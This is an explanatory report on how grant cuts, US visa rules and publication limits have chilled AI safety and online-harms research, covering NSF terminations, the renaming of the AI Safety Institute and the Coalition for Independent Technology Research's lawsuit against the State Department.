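# Chilling effects on AI safety researchers: grant cuts, visa rules and limits on publication

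## What is a chilling effect, and how can one reach AI safety research?

A chilling effect occurs when people hold back lawful speech or research because they fear a penalty, whether or not anyone would have imposed it. Some researchers who study the harms of AI and social media report this effect. In *Protecting Science from Government Intimidation*, J. Nathan Matias (2026) describes an early-career computer scientist in online safety under the pseudonym "Blake." In 2025 Blake was publishing a peer-reviewed article and planned to look for a job. Employers in the field count international talks when they hire and promote, so Blake would normally have traveled to present the work. But the US State Department had adopted a visa policy against foreigners whom it considered complicit in censoring Americans, and Blake had to consider the possibility of being detained and deported. Blake stayed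 home and changed research focus.

Matias reports no step by any official against Blake. The threat alone deterred Blake, and this kind of harm is hard to see from outside because it consists of talks not given and studies not started. The case is weak evidence, since it concerns one anonymous person and Matias, a professor at Cornell University, has a side in the dispute. According to the complaint that Protect Democracy (2026), a legal advocacy group, helped to file, Matias sits on the board of the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, the membership body that sued to overturn the policy. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026) also lists a declaration by Matias supporting the suit. A federal court suspended the policy in July 2026 while the case proceeds.

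### Origin in US free-speech law

The term "chilling effect" comes from cases on the First Amendment, which bars the US government from abridging free speech. *Chill* (Chemerinsky and Chemerinsky, 2026) traces its first use in those cases to 1952, when Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote a separate opinion in a challenge to Oklahoma's loyalty oath. In the 1960s the Supreme Court used the idea as a basis for its decisions, including three described in the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Chilling Effect*. In *Baggett v. Bullitt* (1964), the Court struck down loyalty oaths for Washington state employees because they could not tell what they were swearing to. The justices reasoned that the threat of a sanction can deter people almost as strongly as the sanction itself. *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) concerned a rule that people had to sign up at the post office before they could receive communist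 literature. The rule carried no punishment, but people who wanted the material might be afraid to ask for it. In *Dombrowski v. Pfister* (1965), the Court let federal judges halt prosecutions under a Louisiana law on subversive groups, because a successful appeal would not help other people who had kept quiet in the meantime.

Later rulings limited claims based on a chilling effect. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), activists challenged the army's files on political protesters, and the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that a "subjective" chill was no substitute for a specific harm, present or threatened. One of the majority's reasons, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, was that people willing to put their names to a lawsuit were obviously not chilled. This reasoning makes a chill hard to prove, because the people best able to prove it in public are those it has affected least. In the visa case,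 for example, some of the coalition's members would not let its lawyers describe their experiences, even anonymously.

The Court repeated its rule in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), on government surveillance, and government lawyers relied on *Clapper* to defend the visa policy. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) rejected the argument. The State Department had already acted against the heads of two of the coalition's member organisations and had announced that it was ready to add names, so researchers doing the same work did not have to guess whether they could be targeted. Other judges might decide differently. Chemerinsky and Chemerinsky argue that the Supreme Court has never settled when a claim of chill is enough, and that its decisions are inconsistent as a result.

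As Youn (2013) defines it, a First Amendment chill arises when government action indirectly deters a speaker. This legal definition leaves out a company that frightens its own staff. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects of Trump’s War on Free Speech Extend Far Beyond Campus* (2026) quotes the legal scholar Jon Penney and the security expert Bruce Schneier, who use the term more broadly for the tendency of people under threat to censor and restrain themselves for self-protection. The threat can come from an employer or a government. An outright ban is different from a chill. The free-speech group FIRE cites the law professor Alexander Bickel's remark that "the criminal statute chills, the prior restraint freezes". By that standard, an AI company freezes a paper when it refuses to release it, and chills research if its staff then decide not to propose other papers.

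### Three mechanisms

Matias names three ways in which a threat to a few people can change a whole field: intimidation, peer influence and selection.

An authority can intimidate researchers by penalising a few people, or announcing that it may, while leaving the offence vague. Each researcher who might be covered then has to estimate the risk. A researcher has reason to hold back when p × L is greater than v, where p is the chance of the penalty, L is the loss it would bring and v is the value of giving the talk or publishing the paper. For a researcher on a visa, L can be a home, a job and a family's right to stay, so even a very small p is reason to skip a conference. Vagueness raises p for people whom officials may never have had in mind. In *Defending Researchers*, a researcher on a US visa who gave a declaration in the coalition's suit wrote "We all get the message" about the few colleagues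 whom the State Department had publicly barred.

This is close to the standard legal account, set out by Frederick Schauer in 1978 and based on rational choice and deterrence. Penney (2022), in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, considers that account too narrow because people also conform to what they take to be the social norm. In Penney's view, a chill therefore produces safer speech as well as removing speech. Matias describes peer influence as working in this way. When some researchers drop a topic or describe it in blander terms, their colleagues notice and revise their idea of what people in the field normally do. If nobody visible carries on as before, dozens of others adjust, including some who may never have worked out the risk for themselves. Public counter-examples should slow this process, so Matias values the statements defending free inquiry that the Association for Computing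 Machinery and the Association of Internet Researchers made in June 2026.

The evidence for imitation is weaker than the evidence for fear. Matias uses peer influence to explain why so many US scientists censor themselves, and cites a January 2026 survey in which 36% had abandoned plans for at least one project. But their reason was concern about negative consequences, which could be fear rather than imitation. A chill can also pass between colleagues without imitation. The coalition's lawyers write in the complaint that Rebekah Tromble, a US citizen and professor at Northeastern University, stopped much of her work on misinformation and related topics and turned down at least half a dozen speaking invitations out of worry for noncitizen students and collaborators.

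Selection works even if the people doing the selecting are not afraid. Suppose two equally able candidates apply for one post. One has cancelled four of six invited talks abroad and held back a paper, while the other has a full list of talks and papers. The committee compares talks, papers and grants as usual, and appoints the candidate with the longer record. Its members need not know about the threat, let alone approve of it. The person appointed later sits on other committees and trains students, so the effect can outlast the policy that caused it. Matias calls this the most consequential of the three mechanisms and foresees cohorts of leaders full of people who were "lucky, clueless, or compliers".

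Matias gives no measurements for this, and Blake's own experience cannot settle the matter. Blake has missed out on opportunities since the policy began, but so do many good candidates in a crowded market. The complaint does describe one refusal. A promising scholar from abroad, who already had outside funding, asked to join Matias's lab to work on youth mental health, AI and social media. Matias declined as a deliberate precaution, not under an impartial rule, for fear that the government would target the scholar.

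A related mechanism in research funding has been studied more. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which a company chooses scientists from a varied pool whose views and methods suit it, funds them, and lets them work as they please. The funded scientists publish more and rise to positions of prestige, without anyone having to suppress a result or lie. A survey asking researchers whether they have censored themselves will therefore miss selection, because those who prospered can truthfully answer no.

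### Who can apply pressure, and to whom

Governments award and cancel grants, admit or exclude foreigners, and can compel people to hand over documents. Employers write contracts, approve or refuse publication, and dismiss staff. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that scientists in the technology industry generally work under extensive confidentiality agreements and need approval to publish. Companies also have power over outside researchers, who need their data and systems and can be threatened with lawsuits. The coalition was formed in 2022, after Meta demanded that two New York University researchers abandon a study of disinformation on its service. Funders and peers control money and reputation, and they seldom leave a written record of how they use that control.

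Several of these pressures can affect the same people. The US District Court for the District of Columbia recounts the end of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university programme that studied disinformation. A House subcommittee, which regarded such research as a form of censorship, issued a subpoena. The Observatory also faced broad demands for documents and private lawsuits. It lost its funding and its leaders and wound down. That outcome alone doesn't show which pressure was decisive.

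The phrase "AI safety research" covers two communities, which face different pressures. One studies catastrophic risk, such as AI systems that escape human control or help someone build a weapon. The other studies present harms, such as biased decisions, misinformation and dangers to children. Researchers who study present harms often work at universities and non-profit groups and mostly examine products already in public use, so they depend on grants, the platforms' data and, for many of them, a visa. Their work is also politically disputed in the United States, where one side sees content moderation as safety and the other sees it as censorship. Blake belongs to this community, which also includes the fields that the State Department reportedly told consular officers to look for: misinformation, fact-checking, content moderation, compliance, and trust and safety.

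Researchers on catastrophic risk more often need the newest AI models, which a handful of companies control. Many are employees, contractors or invited testers of the firms whose systems they judge. They are more likely to face pressure from a confidentiality agreement, a publication review or the loss of access. It is therefore hard to judge from evidence about visas whether researchers are withholding warnings of catastrophe, or from evidence about company contracts whether research on misinformation is being suppressed.

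### Telling a penalty from something else

Someone with power may cut a researcher's grant or stop a paper from being published because of what the research concluded, or seemed likely to conclude. But losing a grant or being unable to publish can have other causes. A government may have cut a whole programme that included critics among others. A company may have a sound reason for confidentiality, such as protecting users' personal data or keeping a working method of attack secret. Or reviewers may have rejected the work because it was weak. All four can feel the same to the researcher. The reasons people gave at the time, the timing of the decision, the treatment of comparable people and internal documents can help to tell them apart.

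| Explanation | Treatment of comparable people | Reasons, timing and documents |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for a finding | Researchers who reached the opposite conclusion keep their grants, visas or posts | The action follows soon after the finding; memos mention the finding or the viewpoint; the official reason shifts later |
| General cut | Unrelated projects lose money at a similar rate | The decision predates the finding or follows a budget formula |
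| Legitimate confidentiality | The same rule holds back flattering results | The reason names specific information, and the conclusion can appear without it |
| Rejection on the merits | Equally weak work with welcome conclusions fails too | Written reviews identify errors that independent experts also see |

The explanations can overlap, and a good reason can serve as a pretext. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that four Meta staff members gave Congress internal documents to support allegations that the company had hidden research on risks to children in virtual reality and deleted evidence. Meta replied that any such deletions would have been to protect the privacy of minors. A deleted file is consistent with both accounts, but it would help to know whether Meta also deleted children's data from studies with favourable results.

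In the visa case, government lawyers argued that the decision to declare Imran Ahmed, head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, deportable was separate from the visa policy. The US District Court for the District of Columbia compared this argument with officials' earlier statements. A December 2025 memo based the decision on the policy's objectives, and an under secretary had told Congress that Ahmed was one of the policy's targets. The judge treated such statements as evidence, though not conclusive, and found that the lawyers had not persuasively explained them. The judge accepted that the government may act against foreign officials who use state power to suppress speech in the United States, and held only that the coalition was likely to show that the policy selected people by viewpoint.

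Even when a penalty is proven, showing that it silenced other researchers requires knowing what they would have done without it. One member of the coalition told the court that he or she would be substantially more likely to resume public association with the group if the policy were gone. The policy's suspension in July 2026 allows a partial check on such statements. If researchers return to the topics and conferences they gave up, fear of the policy becomes a much better explanation for their absence. Continued absence would be harder to interpret, because a temporary court order may not be enough to make them feel safe.

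## Which research grants were cut, and were critics of AI the target?

In April 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that funds much of university computer science research, began canceling grants. It said that work on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and misinformation no longer matched its priorities. Some of the researchers who lost funding worked on AI, for example on ways to detect deepfakes or on AI tools to reduce bias in medical information. These researchers belonged to the community that studies the present harms of AI. NSF did not list criticism of AI among its reasons for the cuts.

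### How NSF awards a grant and how it can end one

A university submits a researcher's proposal to NSF, and other scientists review it. NSF judges proposals by two criteria set in law, Intellectual Merit (the potential to advance knowledge) and Broader Impacts (the potential to benefit the country) (NSF, 2025). A program officer evaluates the project and a separate division makes the final decision, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025).

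The New York Times' *National Science Foundation Terminates Hundreds of Active Research Awards* (2025) reports that, under the second criterion, NSF used to consider how well a project could draw women, minorities and people with disabilities into science. Applicants whose research was not about diversity therefore had good reason to write about it, and in 2025 they could lose their grants because of those passages. Ashley Dayer of Virginia Tech lost funding for a study of bird feeders, apparently because it also sought to involve disabled people and people of color, according to IBJ's *Federal science cuts roil university labs*.

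Grants usually run for several years. NSF staff would normally look for evidence that a recipient had broken a grant's terms before ending it early, and the recipient could appeal. In 2025 the agency instead relied on federal grant rules that let it end an award even if the recipient has done nothing wrong. The rules, quoted in National Law Review's *No Take-Backs* (2026), apply when an award "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities". NSF concluded that researchers had nothing to appeal, since it alleged no fault. It repaid costs up to the date of termination, and the researchers lost the rest of the grant.

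### What the agency cut

NSF's director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, published the new priorities on 18 April 2025. The agency would no longer support research aimed at combating misinformation, disinformation (deliberate falsehood) or "malinformation" (true information used to mislead) that "could be used to infringe" on Americans' speech rights. It objected to work that "advances a preferred narrative about significant matters of public debate".

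Termination notices followed at once. A spreadsheet obtained by Nextgov/FCW listed about 430 grants worth $328 million. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting office, counted 402 grants worth $233 million. Its officials had been at NSF since 14 April. *Misinformation Research at the National Science Foundation* (Bainbridge, 2025) reports that NSF's own list had grown to 1,752 grants by 23 May. University associations that later sued put the value at more than $1 billion. Such totals can include money already spent. In June 2026, Scott calculated for the tracking project Grant Witness that $762 million had remained unspent on the NSF grants that were still terminated (*NSF grant data update*, 2026).

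Most of these grants had little to do with AI. AERA's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (2025) counts 800 in science education and nearly 300 in the social and behavioural sciences. Nearly 200 belonged to Harvard and were cut as part of a wider termination of that university's grants.

Several of the cancelled projects did involve AI, although of the three below only the deepfake project dealt with a harm that AI itself causes:

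- Researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology wanted to design a tool to detect videos and photos fabricated with AI, according to Myers (2025), in *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants to Study Online Misinformation*.
- Shiri Dori-Hacohen's project used AI to find and counter biased or false health information that disproportionately hurts minority groups, as described in Indicator's *NSF cuts millions in committed support for misinformation research*.
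- Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado Boulder was working to dispel misconceptions about AI and teach people how it works. IBJ points out that AI literacy was also a priority of Trump's education department.

The closest available measure of the share covers only misinformation. Bainbridge searched NSF's grant abstracts and found that 68 of the 1,752 cancelled grants, about 4%, mentioned misinformation or disinformation. The search would miss projects on deepfakes or biased algorithms that used neither word, and it includes projects in which misinformation was a side issue.

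A small field can lose a large share of its grants even if it accounts for few of the total cuts. Bainbridge's search found 314 abstracts, and most of the projects that weren't cancelled had already finished. Indicator wrote to the lead researchers on 136 grants that NSF might have cut and heard back from 28, most of whom had lost their funding. It confirmed at least 25 terminations, worth $24.5 million, of which about $7.5 million was unspent. People who had lost a grant had more reason to reply, so the true termination rate may be lower, but it was probably still far above the rate for NSF researchers in general, since the first wave of cuts ended only a tiny portion of the agency's grants.

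### New instructions at the AI Safety Institute

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop tests and guidelines for AI, with help from a consortium of companies, universities and other groups. The institute did not work mainly through grants. In March 2025 NIST sent consortium members a new research agreement. Wired obtained it and compared it with the old one in a report that EMEA Tribune republished as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*.

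NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members. It also dropped the development of tools to authenticate content and label synthetic content. It replaced these with a request to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". The earlier agreement had encouraged researchers to find and fix biases related to gender, race, age and wealth, according to B&T.

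Officials did target the field's own terms in this agreement, so it is better evidence of hostility to AI safety research than anything in NSF's priorities. But the new text changed what the institute wanted from its partners. Under this kind of agreement, a federal laboratory can share staff and equipment with partners but cannot pay them, so the change did not in itself take a grant from anyone.

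In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reports that the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had described a focus on reducing the risks of models and on watermarking, while the new centre's duties include opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's announcement kept some safety work, including tests for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks. In 2026 NIST also renamed the institute's consortium, which had about 280 members, according to FedScoop. The consortium's declared focus is now AI innovation and adoption, and it has six task groups on measurement and evaluation, The National (2026) reports.

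The change therefore affected the two safety communities unequally. It dropped work on bias and synthetic content but kept tests for dangerous capabilities, which matter more to researchers on catastrophic risk, under the heading of security. Britain had made a similar choice in February 2025, when its government turned the AI Safety Institute into the AI Security Institute and announced that it would no longer focus on bias or the spread of disinformation, according to Fortune (2025).

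### The case for the cuts and the researchers' reply

NSF based its misinformation rule on an executive order of 20 January 2025, in which Trump accused the previous administration of violating Americans' speech rights "under the guise of combatting" misinformation. According to Myers, many conservatives believe that officials used researchers at universities and non-profit groups as proxies to get posts removed from Facebook, X and YouTube. On that view, grants for misinformation research subsidise censorship, and ending them protects speech. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative advocacy group, welcomed the cuts and disputed the New York Times's statement that there was no evidence the studies had led to censorship.

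The government also defends the cuts on grounds that do not depend on the censorship charge. NSF says it has always set priorities within the policies of Congress and the administration, and that it owes taxpayers an efficient use of their money. Solicitor General D. John Sauer told the Supreme Court that the government has "significant flexibility when it acts as patron to subsidize speech", and that losing it would hamstring every future administration, according to Mint's *Trump Rejected by Supreme Court in Bid to End ‘DEI’ Grants*. Justice Department lawyers added that the researchers could still seek private funding, according to CalMatters' *U.S. Supreme Court rejects Trump’s effort to impose DEI policies* (2026).

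Researchers reply that their critics confuse studying falsehoods with technology companies' decisions about what to remove. None of the grant abstracts the New York Times reviewed called for censoring content. Indicator found no study that appeared to work directly with a platform to take posts down, and some projects looked for alternatives to removal. Drew Margolin of Cornell University, for example, wanted to help people counter harassment and misinformation without content moderators or regulators. Eric Wustrow of the University of Colorado Boulder lost a grant for work against internet censorship in China and Iran. Both Trump's first administration and Biden's had funded misinformation research, with Indicator counting 174 grants under Trump and 207 under Biden.

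Abstracts cannot settle the dispute, because a platform could use a detection tool to delete posts whatever its designers intended. But by that standard, almost any research on recognising falsehoods "could be used" to suppress speech, and NSF's published explanation cites no cancelled study that had been used that way. The argument about priorities is stronger, at least for future awards. It is harder to apply to a project halfway through, when a researcher has already hired students, relying on a multi-year grant. Private money is a poor substitute at short notice, and the companies and philanthropists who provide it can exert pressures of their own.

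### What the courts restored

Researchers won their main victory in *Thakur v. Trump*, a class action brought at the University of California. In June 2025 District Judge Rita Lin ordered NSF and two other agencies to restore grants while the case proceeded, and NSF reinstated 114 awards by the end of the month. The order covered researchers whose grants the agencies had ended by form letter, without an explanation specific to the project, and those who had lost grants because of Trump's orders against DEI.

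On appeal, the Ninth Circuit upheld the order for the DEI group only (*Thakur v. Trump*, 2026). The form-letter group had argued that the terminations were arbitrary, but in August 2025 the Supreme Court had ruled in a similar dispute over health grants that ordinary federal courts cannot order payment under research grants on such a claim. Those claims belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which handles contract disputes and generally awards money without reinstating grants.

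The DEI group won on free speech. The judges accepted that the government may create a funding programme, define its purpose or close it, but said it may not keep the programme and cut individual grants because it dislikes the viewpoint they express. Government lawyers argued that each grant was itself a "program", and that viewpoint neutrality does not apply to competitive grants. They relied on *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), in which the Supreme Court allowed an arts agency to consider "general standards of decency" when it chose what to fund. The Ninth Circuit pointed out that the *Finley* artists had challenged the general rule, and that the Supreme Court had expressly left open whether an agency could use grants to penalise disfavoured views.

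On 16 November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal. The order therefore stands for NSF and humanities grants with about $59 million left to spend, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants*. The justices gave no reasons, and the Ninth Circuit decided only that the terminations were *likely* unconstitutional. CalMatters reports that University of California researchers have regained almost all of the more than $900 million in federal grants they lost in the first half of 2025.

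Misinformation researchers may get less from this victory than DEI researchers. The plaintiffs blamed eight executive orders, but not the one on censorship. So a Californian whose grant NSF ended only because it studied misinformation would seem to belong to the form-letter group, which lost on appeal. Such a researcher could still bring a free-speech claim, but would have to show that the agency punished a viewpoint. The Ninth Circuit treated DEI as a viewpoint because the term implies that excluding disadvantaged groups is wrong. "Misinformation" looks more like a topic, although NSF's complaint about a "preferred narrative" suggests that the agency saw a viewpoint in it.

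Researchers outside California have had less success. In September 2025, Judge Jia Cobb in Washington declined to restore more than $1 billion in NSF grants and also pointed to the claims court (Higher Ed Dive, *Federal judge declines to restore $1B in grants cut by NSF*). In July 2026, Judge Indira Talwani in Massachusetts ruled for a coalition of states that agencies cannot end a grant over priorities adopted after they awarded it. The ruling restores no money and leaves agencies free to change their priorities for new grants, according to National Law Review. Three California State University professors sued NSF in late October (Jessica Blake, 2026, *CSU System Researchers Sue Trump Administration Over Grant Cancellations*).

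Winning in court has not made the money secure. In April 2026 NSF suspended 18 grants at the University of California, Berkeley, including two that it had ended in 2025 and then restored under the *Thakur* order. One affected team learned of NSF's concerns about "foreign funding" but said it had received none, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration again suspends UC Berkeley research grants* (2026). Because the suspended projects cover a wide range of topics, Ross (2026), in *New Grant Disruptions at NSF*, suspects a new strategy against a university whose staff had beaten the government in court. NSF declined to comment, and the pattern alone does not prove retaliation.

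### Were critics of AI the target?

The 2025 terminations were selective, unlike a general budget cut. NSF named the subjects it was cutting, and in July 2026 filings the agencies in *Thakur* admitted that they had screened grants by keyword. They also confirmed that they had ended no grants for violations of grant terms, according to CalMatters' *White House admits it used keywords to kill billions* (2026).

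A keyword search is a poor way to find critics of AI. Lawyers for the California researchers say that NSF ended a project called "Effects of Leaf Diversity on Aquatic Insect Colonizer Diversity" because of the word "diversity". Indicator describes a cancelled project to create teaching materials about AI; its abstract contained the word "misinformation". The AI projects that were cut seem to have lost their grants mostly because they shared words and themes with subjects that the administration opposed. Someone studying how AI systems escape human control would have had little reason to use those words, and none of the cancelled projects described in these reports was on catastrophic risk. Many of the cancelled projects were also unfinished, so they were more likely cut for their topics than for their results.

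A general decline in new awards has affected AI researchers of every kind. AAU, an association of research universities, found that NSF's computing directorate had made 474 grants by one point in fiscal year 2026, 43% fewer than the average of 838 by the same point in 2021–2024. That directorate also funds work to make AI more capable. The education directorate's awards fell from 500 to 45.

The administration has meanwhile protected AI research as a whole. Its 2026 budget request kept AI funding at current levels while cutting "woke social, behavioral, and economic sciences", according to Michigan Public (2025). In July 2025 NSF announced $20 million for each of five national AI research institutes. This money is for AI in general, so it doesn't show that research on AI's risks is safe from cuts. CAISI's security testing is a closer comparison, and suggests officials will still support work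 on AI's dangers when it concerns weapons or cyberattacks.

Congress has so far prevented the deepest cuts. For 2026, Trump requested about $4.1 billion for NSF, less than half the $9.3 billion it had in 2024. Lawmakers rejected the plan, and Granted AI, a company that advises grant applicants, gives the final figure as $8.75 billion. For 2027, Trump has again proposed cutting the agency's budget by more than half.

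NSF also plans to close its social, behavioural and economic sciences directorate in fiscal year 2027. The directorate distributes about $247 million a year, nearly two-thirds of all federal grants in those fields, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Researchers and faculty sue NSF over axing of its social science unit*. A White House spokesperson defended the administration's preference for "hard sciences" over "ideologically-driven 'social sciences'". Researchers sued in November 2026 to stop the closure, and their complaint lists the use and effects of AI among the subjects that would lose support. The closure would end this funding for social scientists regardless of whether they consider AI dangerous.

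## How have US visa rules affected researchers who study technology's harms?

Foreign researchers who lose their visas may have to leave the country, while a researcher who loses only a grant can look for other money. The visa policy that kept "Blake" at home began in May 2025, when the State Department announced action against foreigners "complicit in censoring Americans". By the end of the year, the department was applying it to people who study present harms such as hate speech and misinformation, or who moderate online content.

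### From foreign officials to fact-checkers

The policy uses a power in immigration law that officials call "3C", after its place in the statute. It lets the Secretary of State bar a foreigner whose entry or activities would have "potentially serious adverse foreign policy consequences". A matching provision lets the government deport foreigners who already live in the United States, including lawful permanent residents (green card holders). Under either provision, the Secretary may not act because of beliefs, statements or associations that would be lawful in the United States, unless he or she personally finds that a compelling foreign policy interest is at stake and notifies four committees of Congress. According to the Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), Congress wrote these rules to replace McCarthy-era ones. A House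 report gave the former Shah of Iran as an example of someone whose mere entry could endanger Americans abroad.

Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced the policy on 28 May 2025 in two versions. The official statement, quoted in Law & Crime's *Marco Rubio is the one who's actually engaging in 'brazen' censorship*, concerned foreign officials who threaten to arrest people in the United States over social media posts, or who demand that American platforms adopt global moderation rules. Rubio's post on X referred to "foreign officials and persons", which could include anyone. An internal memo approved five days earlier also covered private individuals and their immediate families, but its examples of censorship all involved state power, such as fines, arrests and demands for users' data.

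The department first used the policy in July 2025 against people who did hold such power. It revoked the visas of Alexandre de Moraes, a justice of Brazil's Supreme Federal Court, and seven other members of the court. Moraes had ordered X to shut down in Brazil in 2024.

In a cable to consular officers on 2 December, the State Department widened the policy to private employees and researchers. The government has acknowledged the cable but never released it, so the public knows its wording only from press reports. Officers were to search applicants' résumés, LinkedIn profiles and media appearances for work in fields such as fact-checking, content moderation, and trust and safety (the protection of users from abuse and fraud). If they found such work, they were to pursue a finding that the applicant was ineligible. Applicants for the H-1B, a work visa that technology companies often use, were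 to receive the closest scrutiny. A day later the department told all H-1B applicants to make their social media profiles public.

On 5 December the European Commission fined X about $140 million under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, partly for failing to give researchers access to data. Under Secretary of State Sarah Rogers sent Rubio a memo of possible responses to the fine. On 23 December Rubio announced visa bans on five Europeans, whom Rogers named on X.

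| Person | Position | Activities that Rogers cited |
|---|---|---|
| Thierry Breton | Former European Commissioner | A 2024 letter to X's owner, Elon Musk, about the platform's duties under EU law |
| Imran Ahmed | Head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate | A report attributing almost two-thirds of anti-vaccine content on social media to twelve people; support for the Digital Services Act |
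| Clare Melford | Head of the Global Disinformation Index, which rates news sites | A report on hate speech; joining an EU code of practice on disinformation |
| Josephine Ballon | Joint head of HateAid, a German group that helps targets of online abuse | An interview on the television programme *60 Minutes* |
| Anna-Lena von Hodenberg | Joint head of HateAid | A petition for researchers' access to platform data |

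Of the five people named, only Breton had held high public office, and he had left it by then. Rubio said the department was ready to expand the list "if others do not reverse course", and Rogers called the five names illustrative. Melford, who lives in Britain, learned by email that she could no longer travel to the United States and had to cancel a trip planned for January. In its strategic plan for 2026–2030, the department promised to use financial sanctions as well as visa restrictions against groups it accuses of censoring Americans.

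### The attempt to deport Imran Ahmed

Ahmed, a permanent resident living in the United States, had more to lose than the other four. In the memo, Rogers recommended that Rubio find Ahmed deportable. Her grounds were that Ahmed had advocated foreign regulation, tried to persuade Google to remove advertisements from two websites, reported on vaccine disinformation, and endorsed HateAid's petition. She added that immigration officers might choose to detain Ahmed. Rubio agreed on 19 December.

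Nobody notified Ahmed directly. He sued in New York on 24 December, and the next day a judge temporarily barred the government from arresting or detaining him. That order was still in force in March 2026.

The Coalition for Independent Technology Research alleges that officials singled out critics of X. Ahmed's organisation had reported a rise in hate speech on X after Musk bought the company, and X had sued it over that research. Rogers's memo gives the allegation some support because its subject was a response to X's fine, which Ahmed had no part in imposing. But the activities she cited were mostly about vaccines, Google and European law, so hostility to X's critics cannot be the whole explanation.

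Ahmed's organisation also studies AI, and has published an investigation of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT as well as investigations of Meta, TikTok and YouTube. But the activities that the complaint quotes from the memo and from Rogers's post do not include work on ChatGPT, and there is no sign that the government tried to deport Ahmed because of his organisation's work on AI.

### What researchers stopped doing

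On 9 March 2026 the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University and Protect Democracy sued on behalf of the Coalition for Independent Technology Research. The coalition has about 500 members in 47 countries, 30 to 40 of them foreigners living in the United States. Ahmed and Melford both lead member organisations, but neither is a party to the suit.

Its lawyers argued that the policy violates the First Amendment by punishing one side of a public debate and using threats to silence it. They argued that it also violates the Fifth Amendment, because "complicit in censoring Americans" is too vague to tell anyone what to avoid. Finally, they argued that the policy is arbitrary and exceeds Rubio's powers, in violation of the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions.

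The complaint describes five members identified only by letters:

- Member A, a research director at a university in the Northeast, won permanent residence as a person of "extraordinary ability", partly for expertise in content moderation. Member A has since moved to topics that seem more politically neutral and no longer writes opinion pieces or travels abroad.
- Member B builds tools that help journalists and researchers detect coordinated deception on social media. Member B has steered the work away from misinformation and avoids mentioning in talks that the tools could identify it.
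- Member C runs a non-profit group that studies extremism and online harms. Member C now does less work on the United States and asked the coalition to take their name off its website.
- Member D, a professor on an H-1B visa, wrote a book about disinformation in the United States and then held no public events to promote it.
- Member E, a professor who studies propaganda, plans to delay publishing any new work during trips abroad until safely back in the country.

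KIOS's *Trump is using immigration policy to suppress speech, lawsuit claims* reports that an adjunct professor who studies online harms to children left the United States for fear of losing a visa or being deported.

A complaint contains allegations, and plaintiffs choose examples that help their case. Firmer evidence comes from declarations listed in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket by Member A; the coalition's director, Brandi Geurkink; and Emma Briant, a British visiting associate professor at Notre Dame. Briant told the court, under her own name, that she censors her writing and considers the risk of detention before accepting even speaking invitations within the United States.

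According to Geurkink's declaration, as recounted by the US District Court for the District of Columbia, the coalition stopped holding events in the United States. It split its 2026 summit into one meeting abroad and one in the United States so that nobody would have to cross the border, which cost tens of thousands of dollars extra. Foreign members refused to put their names to the coalition's report on the state of their field. At the remaining events, many people stopped signing in or writing up their discussions. The coalition also shelved workshops on getting access to platforms' data because its staff were busy advising worried members.

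It is harder to tell how much of this fear came from the visa policy. Member A stayed away from the coalition's summit in Berlin in September 2025, and from a European conference in October where Member A was due to help run a workshop. By then the department had announced visa action under the policy only against Brazilian judges and their families, and the cable was still months away. Rubio's phrase "and persons" may have been enough to worry a content moderation specialist. But the coalition's lawyers say the fear was made worse by the government's arrests of other foreigners over their speech, some of them taken by masked agents and held for long periods far from home. A researcher frightened by those arrests would have reason to stay quiet even if the visa policy ended.

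Three outside groups filed briefs supporting the coalition. *Amicus Briefs Say Trump Immigration Policy Chills Researchers’ Speech* (Bhatti and Muchhal, 2026), written by two former Knight Institute externs, summarises them. The Integrity Institute pointed out that trust and safety staff also deal with scams and images of child abuse, and that foreign staff help platforms work with governments and civil society in their home countries. The International Fact-Checking Network warned that its members would decline to travel and leave some work unpublished, a forecast that does not show how many had already done so.

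### The government's defence

The State Department responded to the lawsuit by saying that "a visa is a privilege, not a right", according to KIOS. Its spokesperson said the US does not have to admit people who deny Americans their constitutional rights. In another statement, about the December cable, the department noted that social media companies had once locked President Trump's accounts and said he did not want other Americans to suffer in the same way.

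This defence works best against someone applying from abroad, because American courts seldom review visa refusals. It is weaker against permanent residents such as Ahmed and Member A, who already have a right to live in the country. It also doesn't address the claim of the coalition, an American organisation that was defending its own ability to publish and meet.

In court, the government's lawyers argued more specifically that the policy targets conduct, not speech. *Dispatch from the Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio District Court* (Radsch, 2026) describes the hearing in May. Radsch belongs to the coalition and sympathises with its case. According to Radsch, the government's lawyer, Zack Lindsey, argued that the people affected had worked for or with foreign governments, so officials were responding to their actions. Lindsey told the judge that someone with no such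 link who simply advocates content moderation "has nothing to fear from this policy".

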